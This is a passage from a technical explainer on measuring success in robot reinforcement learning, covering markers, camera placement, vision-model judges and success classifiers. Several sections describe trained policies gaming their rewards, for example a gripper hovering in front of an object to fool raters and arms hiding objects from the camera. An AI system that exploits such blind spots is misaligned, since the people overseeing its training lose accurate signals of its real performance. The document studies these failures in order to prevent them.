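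Dactyl shows how this works. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained its policy entirely in simulation, with a reward calculated from the block's true orientation:

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}

Here d_t is the angle between the block's orientation and the requested one before an action, and d_{t+1} is the angle afterwards. Reaching the requested orientation added 5 to the reward, and dropping the block subtracted 20. The policy needed the equivalent of about 100 years of practice, which the simulator completed in about 50 hours. Getting this reward on a real hand would have required a tracker that worked for all of those years.

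During training, the policy network received only what the real hand could measure: the positions of the fingertips and the block, and how far the block was from the requested orientation. The value network, which predicts future reward, also received exact joint angles and the speeds of the joints and the block. The real hand could not measure all of these reliably, but it didn't need to, because the value network was used only during training.

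The team then trained a separate vision network to estimate the block's position and orientation from three camera images. They took a million states from the simulator and rendered each one with varied lighting, materials and camera positions. The correct positions and orientations again came from the simulator, so nobody had to label the images. On the real hand, the vision network's estimates could replace the block's markers.

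At this stage, motion capture became a way to check the vision system. On 992 real samples, the vision network differed from the tracker by an average of 5.0° and 9.3 mm, compared with errors of 2.7° and 3.1 mm on rendered images. Some of the extra error comes from the tracker's hidden markers and late readings. The policy completed a median of 13 consecutive rotations with the tracker and 11.5 with vision. Each median comes from ten trials, and results ranged from one rotation to 50, so the difference could easily be chance.

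Switching sensors works only if the policy can tolerate the new sensor's errors. When Andrychowicz and colleagues left simulated measurement noise out of training, the median fell from 13 to 8.5 with the tracker and from 11.5 to 3.5 with vision. Dactyl's vision version still relied on motion capture for the positions of the fingertips.

OpenAI's team had also expected the tracker to help train the vision network. *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes early experiments that mixed simulated pictures with real ones labelled using tracking markers. The position readings were late and slightly wrong, and common changes to the equipment made the recordings useless. As the methods improved, the network trained on simulated pictures alone became just as accurate, and the team dropped the real data.

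### Instruments in recent systems

Robots still use markers for difficult work with the fingers. *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) taught a robot hand to turn the layers of a small puzzle cube covered in coded markers. The hand learned from human demonstrations instead of trial and error, but the markers served several functions of a reward channel. They helped select which of the 576 demonstrated turns were good enough to learn from, and they gave the policy the location of the cube's surfaces. They were also used to judge whether a turn had succeeded, which required an error below 15° for three frames in a row. By this measure, the hand succeeded in 297 of 300 attempts.

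When the policy and the success check use the same markers, a tracking error can affect both. If the software misjudges a layer's angle by 10°, the hand may stop 10° short and still be counted as successful. The full solves are stronger evidence, because a misaligned layer tends to jam the next turn. The system solved all ten scrambles, recovering from four failed turns. The paper acknowledges that its tests used a single tagged cube and proposes unmarked objects as a next step.

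Other recent robots work without markers. In *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (2026), a four-legged robot turns a 40 cm cube with its front feet, using its joint readings and two depth cameras on its own body. It walks around the cube and flips it once to record the colours of all six faces. The cube's size makes this easier, since a foot covers much less of it than fingers cover of a 5 cm cube.

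### Why the instruments stay in the laboratory

Instruments are practical when a robot handles the same few objects every day. A factory that already tests its USB cables can use the test result as a reward at almost no extra cost. A robot in a home would need a marker or sensor on everything it handled. Some materials also have no obvious place for a sensor. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to drape cloth, whose shape a few markers would describe poorly. They argue that a hand-programmed reward forces engineers to add sensors or build a separate vision system, and they avoided both by using a reward learned from images. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took a similar approach with a robot hand that practised turning a valve unattended, with a camera as its only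 sensor.

Even a fixed measurement can require manual work for each new object. Nair, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning on the Job*, recorded about 70,000 attempts at inserting 50 different connectors. Before recording each connector, a person placed the robot by hand in a successful grasp position, and a calibration procedure stored the starting pose. The software could then calculate the connector's position relative to the socket, and so whether an attempt had succeeded. This assumes that the connector does not move in the gripper. Sometimes it came loose, and the team had to discard those attempts by hand.

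Nair and colleagues wanted a robot to be able to practise with a connector it had never handled, without anyone calibrating the socket. They used the calibrated results as labels to train a classifier that recognises a successful insertion from a camera image. The classifier supplied the reward during practice on new connectors, which took up to 200 attempts, or about 50 minutes. People counted the final policy's successes because there was no calibrated position to check it against.

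## Where to put the camera

A camera can measure success without a marker or sensor on the object, and one camera can serve many tasks. But it records only what is visible from where it is mounted. In robot learning, the robot's own arm is most likely to block the view, and training determines where the arm goes.

### A gripper that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human judgments instead of a written reward. A person watched two short clips of the robot and picked the one that came closer to the goal. Software fitted a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to increase that reward. The person then compared new clips, mostly ones where the software's prediction of which was better was uncertain. A simulated robot learned to backflip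 from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

A robot was trained to grasp an object using a reward function fitted to human raters' choices. It learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters mistook this for a grasp, so the reward function rewarded it.

A single view makes this possible because it loses depth. In a simple camera, a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z from the lens appears in the image at:

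x = kX/Z, y = kY/Z

Here k is a constant that depends on the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves x and y unchanged, so every point on a straight line through the lens lands on the same spot in the image. A gripper 10 cm in front of an object can therefore overlap it in the image much like a gripper closed around it. Size and shadows still give some clues to distance, but a gripper that moves from 100 cm to 90 cm from the camera looks only about 11% larger, which is easy to miss in a short clip.

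A second camera can show the gap if it looks from a different enough direction. Suppose the two lines of sight cross at an angle θ, and the gripper is a distance d in front of the object as seen from the first camera. In the second camera's picture, the gripper is displaced sideways by the equivalent of about:

d sin θ

A 10 cm gap along one camera's line of sight appears as a 1.7 cm gap to a second camera 10° away, 7.1 cm at 45° and the full 10 cm at 90°. A second camera mounted beside the first therefore adds little for a judge that simply looks at the pictures.

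OpenAI's team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth. In the notation f(h(s)), this changed the reading h without moving the camera, because a hovering gripper and a grasping one were easier to tell apart against the lines. An engineer could try the same with tape on a real workbench.

The camera recorded the scene accurately throughout, so the robot exploited a blind spot and did not tamper with the camera. If a few early clips happened to show the gripper in front of the object, and the raters preferred them, training would have produced more clips like them. Hiring more raters would not have helped much, because they would all have seen the same view.

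### Wrist camera or fixed camera?

Most robot arms that learn from images use a camera on the wrist, a fixed camera beside or behind the robot, or both. A wrist camera gives a close view of whatever is between the fingers, and the forearm rarely blocks it. However, the gripper takes up much of the picture, and the object's destination may be out of view. The camera also moves with the hand, so the policy partly controls the images used to judge success. A fixed camera can show the object and its destination together against a steady background, but the object may look small, and the arm can pass in front of it.

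Two studies with three authors in common differ on whether the wrist view or the external view is better. Both used vision-language models, general models that take images and text and answer in text, to estimate a robot's progress on its task. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) found that every method it compared did best with the wrist view. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini did best with the external view alone.

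| | *ROVER* | *SOLE-R1* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the camera comparison | Simulated kitchen tasks, such as moving food from a counter to a cabinet | 10 simple tasks in the Meta-World simulator |
| Judge | Mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-5 and Gemini |
| Views compared | Wrist, fixed left, fixed right | External, wrist, both together |
| Measure of quality | Agreement with true progress in recorded videos, and errors in describing each frame | Success rate of policies trained on the judge's scores |
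| Best view | Wrist | External |
| Suggested reason | In fixed views, something hides the object or gripper at times | The gripper often blocks or fills the wrist view |

Both teams suspect that something blocked the weaker view, so the results may conflict less than they seem to. A kitchen robot reaches into cabinets, sinks and microwaves, where the object is easily hidden from a camera off to one side. The *ROVER* team also placed its fixed cameras far enough back to show the whole arm, which leaves fewer pixels for the object. Meta-World tasks mostly involve a single object on an open table, so an external camera has a clearer view.

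The studies also measured different things. *ROVER* calculated true progress from two distances in the simulator, from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. A wrist camera shows the first very well. The *SOLE-R1* comparison counted finished tasks, a measure that depends more on what happened to the object.

The choice of model could matter too. GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes reported several robots when they received a wrist view and an external view combined in one image, so *SOLE-R1* gave them only the view over the robot's shoulder in its experiments on real arms. The paper's own model, also called SOLE-R1, was trained specifically to judge robot videos and received both views.

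Finally, the *ROVER* videos were a fixed collection of good attempts and attempts disrupted by random movements, whereas policies in the *SOLE-R1* experiments trained on the judge's scores and could find poses that it misread. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause. For the general models, the most common cause, at 35% to 42% of failures, was that the judge reported success when the pictures contradicted it. For example, a judge might mistake an object hidden from view for one that the robot had lifted.

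SOLE-R1 made that mistake in only 9% of its failures. More often, in 29% of failures, an incomplete view left the object's state ambiguous. SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores in these cases, which makes it harder to exploit but can withhold reward from an arm that is making progress.

Neither study changed one factor at a time, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. A fairer test would use the same tasks and the same judge with each camera, then measure the judge's accuracy on recordings and the success of policies trained on its scores. The *SOLE-R1* result is more relevant to choosing a reward because its policies were trained on the scores. But it covers ten easy simulated tasks and models that newer ones have since replaced, so it is weak evidence that external cameras are better in general.

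### The best angle depends on the task

Even among external cameras, no single position is best. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed a simulated humanoid from four directions, a quarter turn apart. A model scored how well each video matched a written description, and the team added a reward based on these scores to the simulator's own task reward.

For a difficult sitting task, training with the two side views gave average returns of 659 and 724 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 528 and 452 for the other two views. The team points out that the distance between the robot and the chair is easier to judge from the side. Difficulty judging depth also misled the raters in 2017. For running, one of the views that did badly for sitting was the best, with a return of 875 compared with 568 to 651 for the others. For standing, the choice of view made almost no difference.

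The full *MVR* system uses all four directions, but only one per filmed attempt, chosen at random. This costs no more than filming from a single direction. The system then learns to score the simulator's state instead of the picture, using comparisons between videos:

probability that video A fits the task better than video B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. The learned score has to reproduce these probabilities from the robot's states alone. Because the videos are filmed from different angles, a bias towards one camera angle tends to average out.

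The mixture of views raised returns by almost 100 points over the 90° side view alone on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, standing, returns were already close to the maximum. Compared with the best single view for each task, the mixture was 33 points better for sitting but 126 points worse for running. These differences are uncertain because each figure averages three training runs, which often varied by more than 100 points. The mixture seems most useful when a builder does not know in advance which view is best.

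A real robot can't use this method directly because it has no simulator state to attach the learned score to. If the judge works from pictures, the camera that shows the outcome has to be recording when it happens.

### What happens when the decisive view is missing

Liang and colleagues tested this with RRM-Bench-1K, their collection of real-robot videos. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt. Annotators first established what had happened, using whichever views showed it, then labelled each view by whether it showed enough to judge the task. They rated 715 videos as sufficient, 374 as partial and 28 as insufficient. Because the two labels are separate, a successful placement still counts as successful in a video that doesn't show it.

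For 347 of the partial or insufficient videos, the collection also had a sufficient view of the same attempt. This made it possible to change only the camera and see how much the judge's accuracy fell. For each one-second step in which the true progress changed, the test asked whether the judge's score moved in the right direction. The results use Macro-F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

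Macro-F1 = (F1 for rises + F1 for falls) / 2

Precision for falls is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the judge detected. The same definitions apply to rises. About 90% of the steps in the full collection were rises, so a program that always answered "rising" would score 0.474.

| Judge | Type | Sufficient view | Partial or insufficient view |
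|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | Trained on robot tasks | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| Robometer-4B | Trained on robot tasks | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | Trained on robot tasks | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General model | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| GPT-6 Luna | General model | 0.466 | 0.337 |

Scores fell for 24 of the 26 judges that worked from a single view. RynnValue-8B, which estimates how many seconds remain until a task is done, went from clearly better than the "always rising" program to slightly worse. SOLE-R1's score barely changed, but it was not much above 0.474 even with a sufficient view, so it had little accuracy to lose.

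One of the videos shows how a poor camera view can leave a successful robot with almost no reward. The robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. The front camera showed every step, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final progress score of 1.00. The wrist camera was facing the front of the drawer and did not capture the placement. From that view, the same model gave the attempt 0.04. Another judge model, Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0, gave a higher final score from the wrist view than from the front, so a poor view can raise or lower the score.

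### Judges that cannot say "I can't tell"

In 22 of the videos, the camera showed no evidence about the task. Six of the seven general models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of comparisons between two moments from these videos. When the models scored a whole video at once, their scores stayed almost flat. A flat score makes more sense when nothing is visible, but it looks the same as the score of a robot that has stopped making progress.

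None of the judges could report missing evidence, partly because of how the test was designed. A general model comparing two moments had to answer +1 or −1, choosing the better-supported direction if the evidence was ambiguous. For whole videos, it had to score every frame from 0 to 100. The judges trained on robot tasks also always returned a score. The test therefore doesn't show whether a general model would answer "can't tell" if the instructions allowed it.

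Liang and colleagues found few existing methods that come close to this. The model ProgressLM can label a question unanswerable, but it does so when a video does not match its reference demonstration, not when the camera misses the outcome. WARP-RM and RARM represent uncertainty in their progress estimates, but nobody has tested whether that uncertainty rises when the decisive view is missing.

If the judge can abstain, the builder must still decide whether to give those attempts a reward or discard them. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts: four visible successes, three visible failures and three failures that the arm hides from the camera. Discarding the hidden attempts gives a success rate of 4 out of 7, or 57%, when the true rate is 40%. A policy whose failures were hidden more often would score even higher. Scoring every hidden attempt as 0 avoids this, but it also penalises successes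 that the camera misses. This rewards the policy for finishing where the camera can see the result, which may be acceptable if such positions are easy to reach. Otherwise, the system could request another view or a human check before it assigns a reward.

### Do more cameras help?

Several cameras can show what one misses, if the judge can combine their views. Liang and colleagues gave some judges pictures from up to three cameras at once. Robo-Dopamine has a separate input for each camera, and four versions of it improved by 0.07 to 0.10 in Macro-F1 on the three-camera videos. SOLE-R1, given one external view and one wrist view, improved by about 0.05. Where the cameras were properly synchronised, all five did better with a poor main view plus the other cameras than with a sufficient view alone.

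Part of the Robo-Dopamine improvement may come from how the team ran the single-camera test. The model takes three pictures as input, so they gave it the same picture three times, which may have lowered the single-camera score.

The comparison is cleaner for GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model. When it compared two moments, its Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 with the main view alone to 0.727 with three views. Seeing the three views together also beat a majority vote over its separate single-view answers, which suggests it combined information across them. It improved by a similar amount when each view was sufficient on its own, so extra cameras seem to do more than replace missing evidence.

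Flora-Rewarder, however, which received the views tiled into a single image, did not improve. When general models scored whole videos instead of pairs of moments, a majority vote over single views worked better than giving them all the views together. On 18 clips, changing which camera came first also altered the judges' predicted direction more often than running the same input again, by 10 to 49 percentage points depending on the judge. A builder should therefore keep the cameras in the same order during testing and training.

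One possible improvement is to tell the judge where the cameras are. Liang and colleagues describe AnyviewMeter, a version of Robometer adapted to several views, which also receives camera rays, the lines from the camera toward whatever appears in each part of the image. If a gripper and an object overlap in one picture but lie on clearly separate rays in another, the geometry shows that they are apart. AnyviewMeter was not among the 27 judges in the benchmark, so those results do not show how much this helps. The method also depends on accurate camera positions. A fixed camera's position has to be measured again after someone bumps it, and a wrist camera's rays change whenever the arm moves.

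### A procedure for placing cameras

No camera position works for every task, so it makes sense to identify the fact that decides success before choosing a mount. For the plug and socket, the procedure could go as follows.

1. **Name the decisive visual fact.** "The plug is in" is too vague. A better version is "there is no gap between the plug's collar and the face of the socket". It should also say when the fact is visible. For the bottle opener, that is before the drawer closes, because afterwards no outside camera can show it.

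2. **List the poses that hide or imitate it.** Move the arm by hand through likely failures, such as a plug resting on the rim, a plug wedged at an angle, and a gripper holding the plug in front of the socket along the camera's line of sight. Photograph each one alongside a real success. If a person can't tell the two pictures apart, a classifier trained on that view is unlikely to do so reliably.

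3. **Add a view that shows the fact in those poses.** A camera looking down on the socket loses the gap behind the gripper, while a low camera at right angles to the direction of insertion shows it from the side. If the fingers block that view too, the second camera may need to go on the opposite side, or the robot may need to let go and back away before the judge takes its picture.

The final check should use the image that the judge receives. *SOLE-R1*, for example, cropped and resized its real camera images to 384 by 384 pixels before scoring them. If such an image covers 40 cm of the workbench, each pixel covers about 1 mm, and a 2 mm gap is about two pixels wide. Moving the camera closer or cropping more tightly around the socket might then help more than adding another camera.

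The builder also needs a rule for when the views disagree. It is better to rely on whichever camera shows the deciding fact at that moment, and to treat the outcome as unknown when none does, than to put the result to a vote. Accepting a success from any one camera would count the gripper that only appears to grasp. The bottle opener in the drawer would be rejected if every camera had to agree, because the wrist camera didn't show it. A majority vote fails whenever two of three cameras have the same blind spot.

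## Training a classifier to recognise success

Once a camera's images show whether the robot has succeeded, software has to recognise success in them. For a single task, the usual tool is a success classifier, a neural network trained on labelled images of that task to detect whether it is done. An operator can record the images in minutes, but keeping the classifier accurate while a policy trains on its outputs is much harder.

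### A classifier in five minutes

The robot arms that Luo and colleagues taught to assemble a motherboard and flip objects in a pan learned from classifiers of this kind. Their system, HIL-SERL, works in five steps:

1. Choose the cameras and crop their images. Wrist cameras come first, and side cameras join them where the wrist view misses part of the scene. Software crops each image to the area that matters and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels.
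2. Record examples. An operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it is complete. Images recorded at that point are positives, and all the others are negatives. About ten attempts of ten seconds each supply roughly 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, which takes about five minutes.
3. Train the classifier. A network that has already learned from a large photo collection turns each image into a set of features, and a small network on top learns to separate positives from negatives.
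4. Add examples of its errors. If the classifier accepts failures or rejects successes, the operator records more images of those cases. Accuracy on the evaluation images is generally above 95%.
5. Train the policy. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises with the classifier's verdict as its reward, and the operator takes over briefly when it goes wrong.

| Task | Classifier's cameras | Classifier accuracy | Longest episode | Training time | Success with imitation learning |
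|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | Two wrist | 97% | 100 frames | 1.5 hours | 29% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | One side | 96% | 120 frames | 2.5 hours | 26% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | Two wrist, one side | 98% | 200 frames | 2 hours | 41% |
| Handing an object from arm to arm | One side | 99% | 200 frames | 2.5 hours | 79% |
| Fitting a timing belt | Two side | 96% | 200 frames | 6 hours | 2% |
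| Flipping an object in a pan | One wrist | 97% | 100 frames | 1 hour | 46% |

On each of these tasks, the HIL-SERL policy succeeded in all 100 final trials. The last column shows results for policies that learned only to copy human demonstrations and corrections. For one other task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, a person rather than a classifier labelled every attempt. The team also chained the motherboard skills together, and the computer then booted, which is good evidence of success that doesn't depend on a classifier.

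The results depended on demonstrations and corrections as well as the classifier. Without either, the system scored 0% on the three tasks where the team tried this. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it scored 48% on the memory card, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on flipping. The operator steered the policy towards real successes, and so probably also away from images that the classifier would have misjudged.

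### What 95% accuracy leaves open

When negatives outnumber positives by five to one, a classifier that always answers "not done" is 83% accurate. On 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, a classifier that is 95% accurate makes 60 mistakes. If all 60 are missed successes, it rejects 30% of finished tasks but never rewards a failure. If all 60 are false positives, it accepts 6% of the images of unfinished work. These two classifiers would train very different policies, so a builder needs to measure the two error rates separately.

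The false-positive rate is an average over the negatives the operator recorded. Most frames of an insertion attempt show the arm on its way to the socket, and these are easy to tell from frames of a seated plug. If only 20 of 1,000 negatives show a plug resting on the rim, a classifier that gets all 20 wrong can still have a false-positive rate of only 2%.

The classifier also makes many judgements per attempt. HIL-SERL's policies act ten times a second, so a ten-second failure gives the classifier 100 chances to make a mistake. If each frame of a failed attempt has an independent probability a of a false positive, the chance of at least one false success in n frames is:

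P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly accepts 1% of frames and its errors are independent, it will reward about 63% of failed episodes that last 100 frames (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 87% of those that last 200. To keep that share below 1% over 100 frames, the classifier may wrongly accept only about one frame in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 independent negatives is too small to confirm this, because even a classifier that made no errors on them could have a true error rate of 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would reward 26% of failed 100-frame episodes.

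One remedy is to require several positive frames in a row. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which builds on HIL-SERL, gives the reward only when the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive frames, unless a person confirms success first. The table shows the effect of such a rule over 100 frames with a 1% error rate. In the last column, each false positive has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so errors come in runs that average about ten frames, or one second.

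| Positives required in a row | Failed episodes rewarded, independent errors | Failed episodes rewarded, errors in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 8% |

If errors are independent, requiring a second positive frame removes nearly all false successes. But a plug resting on the rim looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so the last column is probably closer to what happens on a real robot. In that case, the rule removes little besides flickers. Clustering of errors still helps, because the same number of bad frames falls in fewer episodes. This may partly explain why HIL-SERL worked at all, since independent errors at a rate of a few per cent would have rewarded nearly every failed attempt.

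Neither column accounts for a policy being trained to maximise reward. Once training has found a pose that the classifier wrongly accepts, the arm can hold it for any number of frames. Judging each attempt only once, after the arm has let go and backed away, gives the classifier only one chance to be wrong, so a 1% error rate stays at 1%. Attempts take longer because the robot can no longer stop as soon as it succeeds, and the classifier can still accept a failure that looks like a success at the end.

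### Policies that find the errors

Singh and colleagues tested a fixed classifier on a real arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. The arm failed all ten trials of each task. They explain that a policy can produce images unlike any in the classifier's training set, where a "success" result means little, and that the severity of this problem depends strongly on the negative examples used in training.

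An earlier experiment shows that the obvious negative examples, states reached by a randomly moving robot, can work poorly. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, trained a classifier to separate these states from examples of success. A random robot rarely gets near the goal, so the training data contain few near misses from which the classifier could learn to distinguish nearly done from done. A simulated four-legged robot that had to crawl to a point 3 m away finished, on average, 2.7 m from it under one version of the reward and 3.9 m from it under another, which was farther away than it had started.

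In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained networks to predict reward from images and then used the predictions to train simulated robots. Some robots learned behaviour that exploited errors in the predictions. A robot that should have walked stood still in a walking pose. An arm that should have lifted an object dropped it, but the predicted reward stayed high because the gripper was out of the camera's view. Another arm, which should have stacked two cubes, hid all the objects from the camera. Better camera placement might have prevented the last two failures, but the walking robot was already fully visible.

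HIL-SERL also kept its classifier fixed during policy training, and the training succeeded. The classifier's negative examples came from attempts at the actual task, and the operator added examples of the errors that turned up. Demonstrations and corrections kept the policy close to real successes, and training was short. These conditions make the policy less likely to reach an image that the classifier wrongly labels a success, but they don't eliminate such images.

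### Using the policy's own states as negatives

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier as the policy changes. The user's examples of success are the positives, and everything the current policy does is a negative. If the arm starts wedging the plug at an angle, pictures of wedged plugs are added to the negatives, and the classifier scores them lower.

A short derivation shows both why this works and what it costs. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of examples from the user and from the policy. Let p_goal(s) be how often state s occurs among the user's examples and p_policy(s) how often the policy reaches it. For each state, training picks the score D(s) that maximises:

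p_goal(s) · log D(s) + p_policy(s) · log(1 − D(s))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives p_goal(s)/D(s) = p_policy(s)/(1 − D(s)), and therefore:

D(s) = p_goal(s) / (p_goal(s) + p_policy(s))

A wedged plug never occurs in the user's examples, so p_goal is 0 and its score falls to 0 as soon as the policy produces it. If a properly seated plug makes up 10% of the user's examples, its score is 0.99 when the policy reaches that state 0.1% of the time, 0.5 at 10%, and 0.25 at 30%. The score falls as the robot gets better at the task because the classifier has to treat the robot's successes as negatives too. At the two higher rates, a yes-or-no threshold of 0.85 would reject every one of these successes.

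VICE has a partial answer to this. Its classifier looks at states and actions together and has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the known probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the network learns p_θ. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p_θ − log π. In theory, D can fall to 0.5 while p_θ stays high for real successes, but this requires many examples. With only a few, the network can memorise them and reject any new success that looks slightly different. Fu and colleagues supplied 500 to 10,000 success states per task.

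With that many examples, VICE did well in simulation. The crawling robot finished about 0.6 m from its goal, and an arm pushing a cylinder left it less than half as far from its target as it did with the fixed classifier. On both tasks, VICE also beat a reward based on the true outcome, which Fu and colleagues attributed to the partial credit in the learned score.

### Asking a person about the highest scores

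Photographing thousands of successes by hand is tedious, so Singh and colleagues started with 80 success images per task and collected more labels as the robot practised. At fixed intervals, the software selected the image with the highest success score since the last query, and a person labelled whether it showed a success.

Singh and colleagues' system asks for labels on the images that its classifier scores highest. They also tried a common method, asking about the images the classifier is least certain about, and found that it worked poorly. They wanted to stop false positives, which occur only among high-scoring images. Training also pulls the policy towards these images, so a classifier error there would do the most damage.

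The experiments tested the questions alone, an adapted version of VICE alone, and the two together. In the combined method, images that the person confirmed as successes became positive examples for the classifier. Each figure below comes from ten trials on the real arm.

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
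| Cloth over box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The operator labelled fewer than one in 200 of the robot's steps, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours. Given the derivation above, it makes sense to combine VICE with questions to the operator. VICE's unlabelled negatives lower the scores of both exploits and real successes, and the operator's answers put the real successes back among the positives. VICE draws its negatives from everything the robot has done, so an image confirmed as a success still counts as a negative too, and the questions offset the problem without removing it.

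Each percentage comes from ten trials, so luck could explain part of the difference between 60% and 100%, but it could not explain the fixed classifier failing 30 times out of 30. In simulation, with five training runs per method, the fixed classifier also failed in most runs on the two harder tasks.

### Shortcuts that appear as the robot improves

Continual retraining also becomes a problem as the robot improves. Early on, the classifier can separate the user's examples from the robot's attempts by whether the task is done. That difference shrinks as the robot succeeds more often, but the classifier is still trained to separate the two. It then has to rely on other differences, such as the lighting, the starting positions of objects or scratches on the gripper. None of these helps the robot learn the task, and the robot may be unable to change them.

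In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms using 100 human demonstrations per task. As the robot learned, they kept retraining a classifier to tell images of the demonstrations from images of the robot's own attempts. The robot's reward was higher the more its images resembled a demonstration. This method, called adversarial imitation, differs from VICE mainly in using whole demonstrations instead of examples of the finished task.

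One test changed only the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, from light to dark. A robot learning to lift a block then did worse, although the colour is irrelevant to lifting and the training already included random changes to the images. Another test left the gripper unchanged and added two extra blocks to the table. The standard method had learned to lift a block from an otherwise empty table but failed with the extra blocks, apparently because the classifier could use their positions to recognise the particular scenes in the demonstrations.

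Their remedy uses the first frames of each episode. Before the robot has acted, images from demonstrations and attempts contain no evidence about the task. If the classifier can still tell them apart at least half the time, it must be using something irrelevant, so training reverses the classifier's objective on those frames until it can no longer distinguish them. The team also ended attempts early when the classifier's score stayed high for ten steps, so that successes remained rare among the robot's images.

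With both changes, the robot matched the human demonstrators on all four main tasks: lifting, stacking, stacking a toy banana and insertion. It also passed the gripper-colour test. Cutting attempts short without the early-frame rule gave worse results on every task and failed completely at insertion. However, early frames can only reveal differences that exist from the start. They would not reveal, for example, that successful demonstrations always end with the operator's hand near the table.

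*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) also divides image features into causal and spurious ones, and warns that a policy trained on the spurious ones can settle into states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour. The frozen classifier fails through a shortcut that enters once, from the original images, whereas here the robot's own progress keeps creating pressure for new shortcuts.

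### Treating the policy's attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil attribute the problem to the labels. A robot that is learning sometimes succeeds, so labelling all its attempts as failures is wrong, and the share of wrong labels grows as the robot improves. They propose treating the attempts as unlabelled and correcting for the successes among them.

Suppose a share η of the policy's images show success. Let M be the share of the user's known successes that the classifier rejects, A_known the share that it accepts, and A_policy the share of the policy's images that it accepts. Leaving out some details that make the calculation suitable for neural networks, the classifier's loss is:

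loss = η · M + max(0, A_policy − η · A_known)

If η is 30%, a perfect classifier accepts all the known successes and 30% of the policy's images. The second term is then 0.3 − 0.3 × 1 = 0, so it adds no penalty. Under VICE's labels, accepting that 30% would count as an error.

Nobody knows η, the true share of the policy's images that show success, and it rises as the robot learns. If a builder sets it to 50% when the true share is 30%, the classifier can accept failures amounting to 20% of the policy's images without penalty. If the builder sets it to 10%, the classifier is rewarded for rejecting real successes. Xu and Denil kept η fixed and chose its value by trial. In their lifting task, low values made the classifier lean towards calling everything a failure, high values made it call everything a success, and 50% worked best.

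They also measured the effect of the older labels. In ordinary adversarial imitation, the classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer that it had never seen, a clear sign of memorising. With the corrected loss, it accepted every demonstration in both groups throughout, and still rejected recorded failures. The correction also helped with shortcuts. When they changed the shapes of irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the robot's own scene, the corrected version still did nearly as well as possible. These experiments were all in simulation, and the policy received object positions directly, so only the reward depended on images.

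### Recording near misses first

Continual retraining keeps changing the reward, and many builders would prefer to collect better negatives and then freeze the classifier. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) do this in *PAKT*. For each of four insertion tasks, they recorded about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives. They deliberately included hard negatives, which are failures that look a lot like success, such as a memory card that is only partly in, one that sits lower on one side, or one that touches the wrong slot. They then froze the classifier and gave a reward of 1 whenever its score exceeded 0.85.

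Hard negatives also help prevent the classifier from learning shortcuts, such as recognising an open gripper instead of a seated plug. This could happen in HIL-SERL's USB task, which counts as finished only when the connector is fully inserted and the gripper has released it. A few dozen images of an open gripper beside a half-inserted connector would remove that shortcut. The most useful negatives look the same as a success except for the detail that determines whether the task succeeded.

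PAKT's policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of their final trials, but this is little evidence that the hard negatives helped. Johannsmeier and Narang consider them important for reducing false positives, yet they did not train a policy without them. Their experiments compared robot controllers and ways for a person to guide the arm. With HIL-SERL's original controller, success was 88% on the memory card, averaged over five training runs, and 85% on a power connector. A new controller raised these to 99% and 98% with the same procedure for training the classifier, so a good classifier evidently does not make up for a poor controller.

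Hard negatives are also limited by what people can anticipate. A person can list the ways a plug might sit crookedly, but is less likely to predict that the arm will hide every object from the camera. To catch unexpected failures like this, the builder has to watch the policy train and add them as negatives when they occur, as in HIL-SERL's fourth step.

### Updating a classifier without its own verdicts

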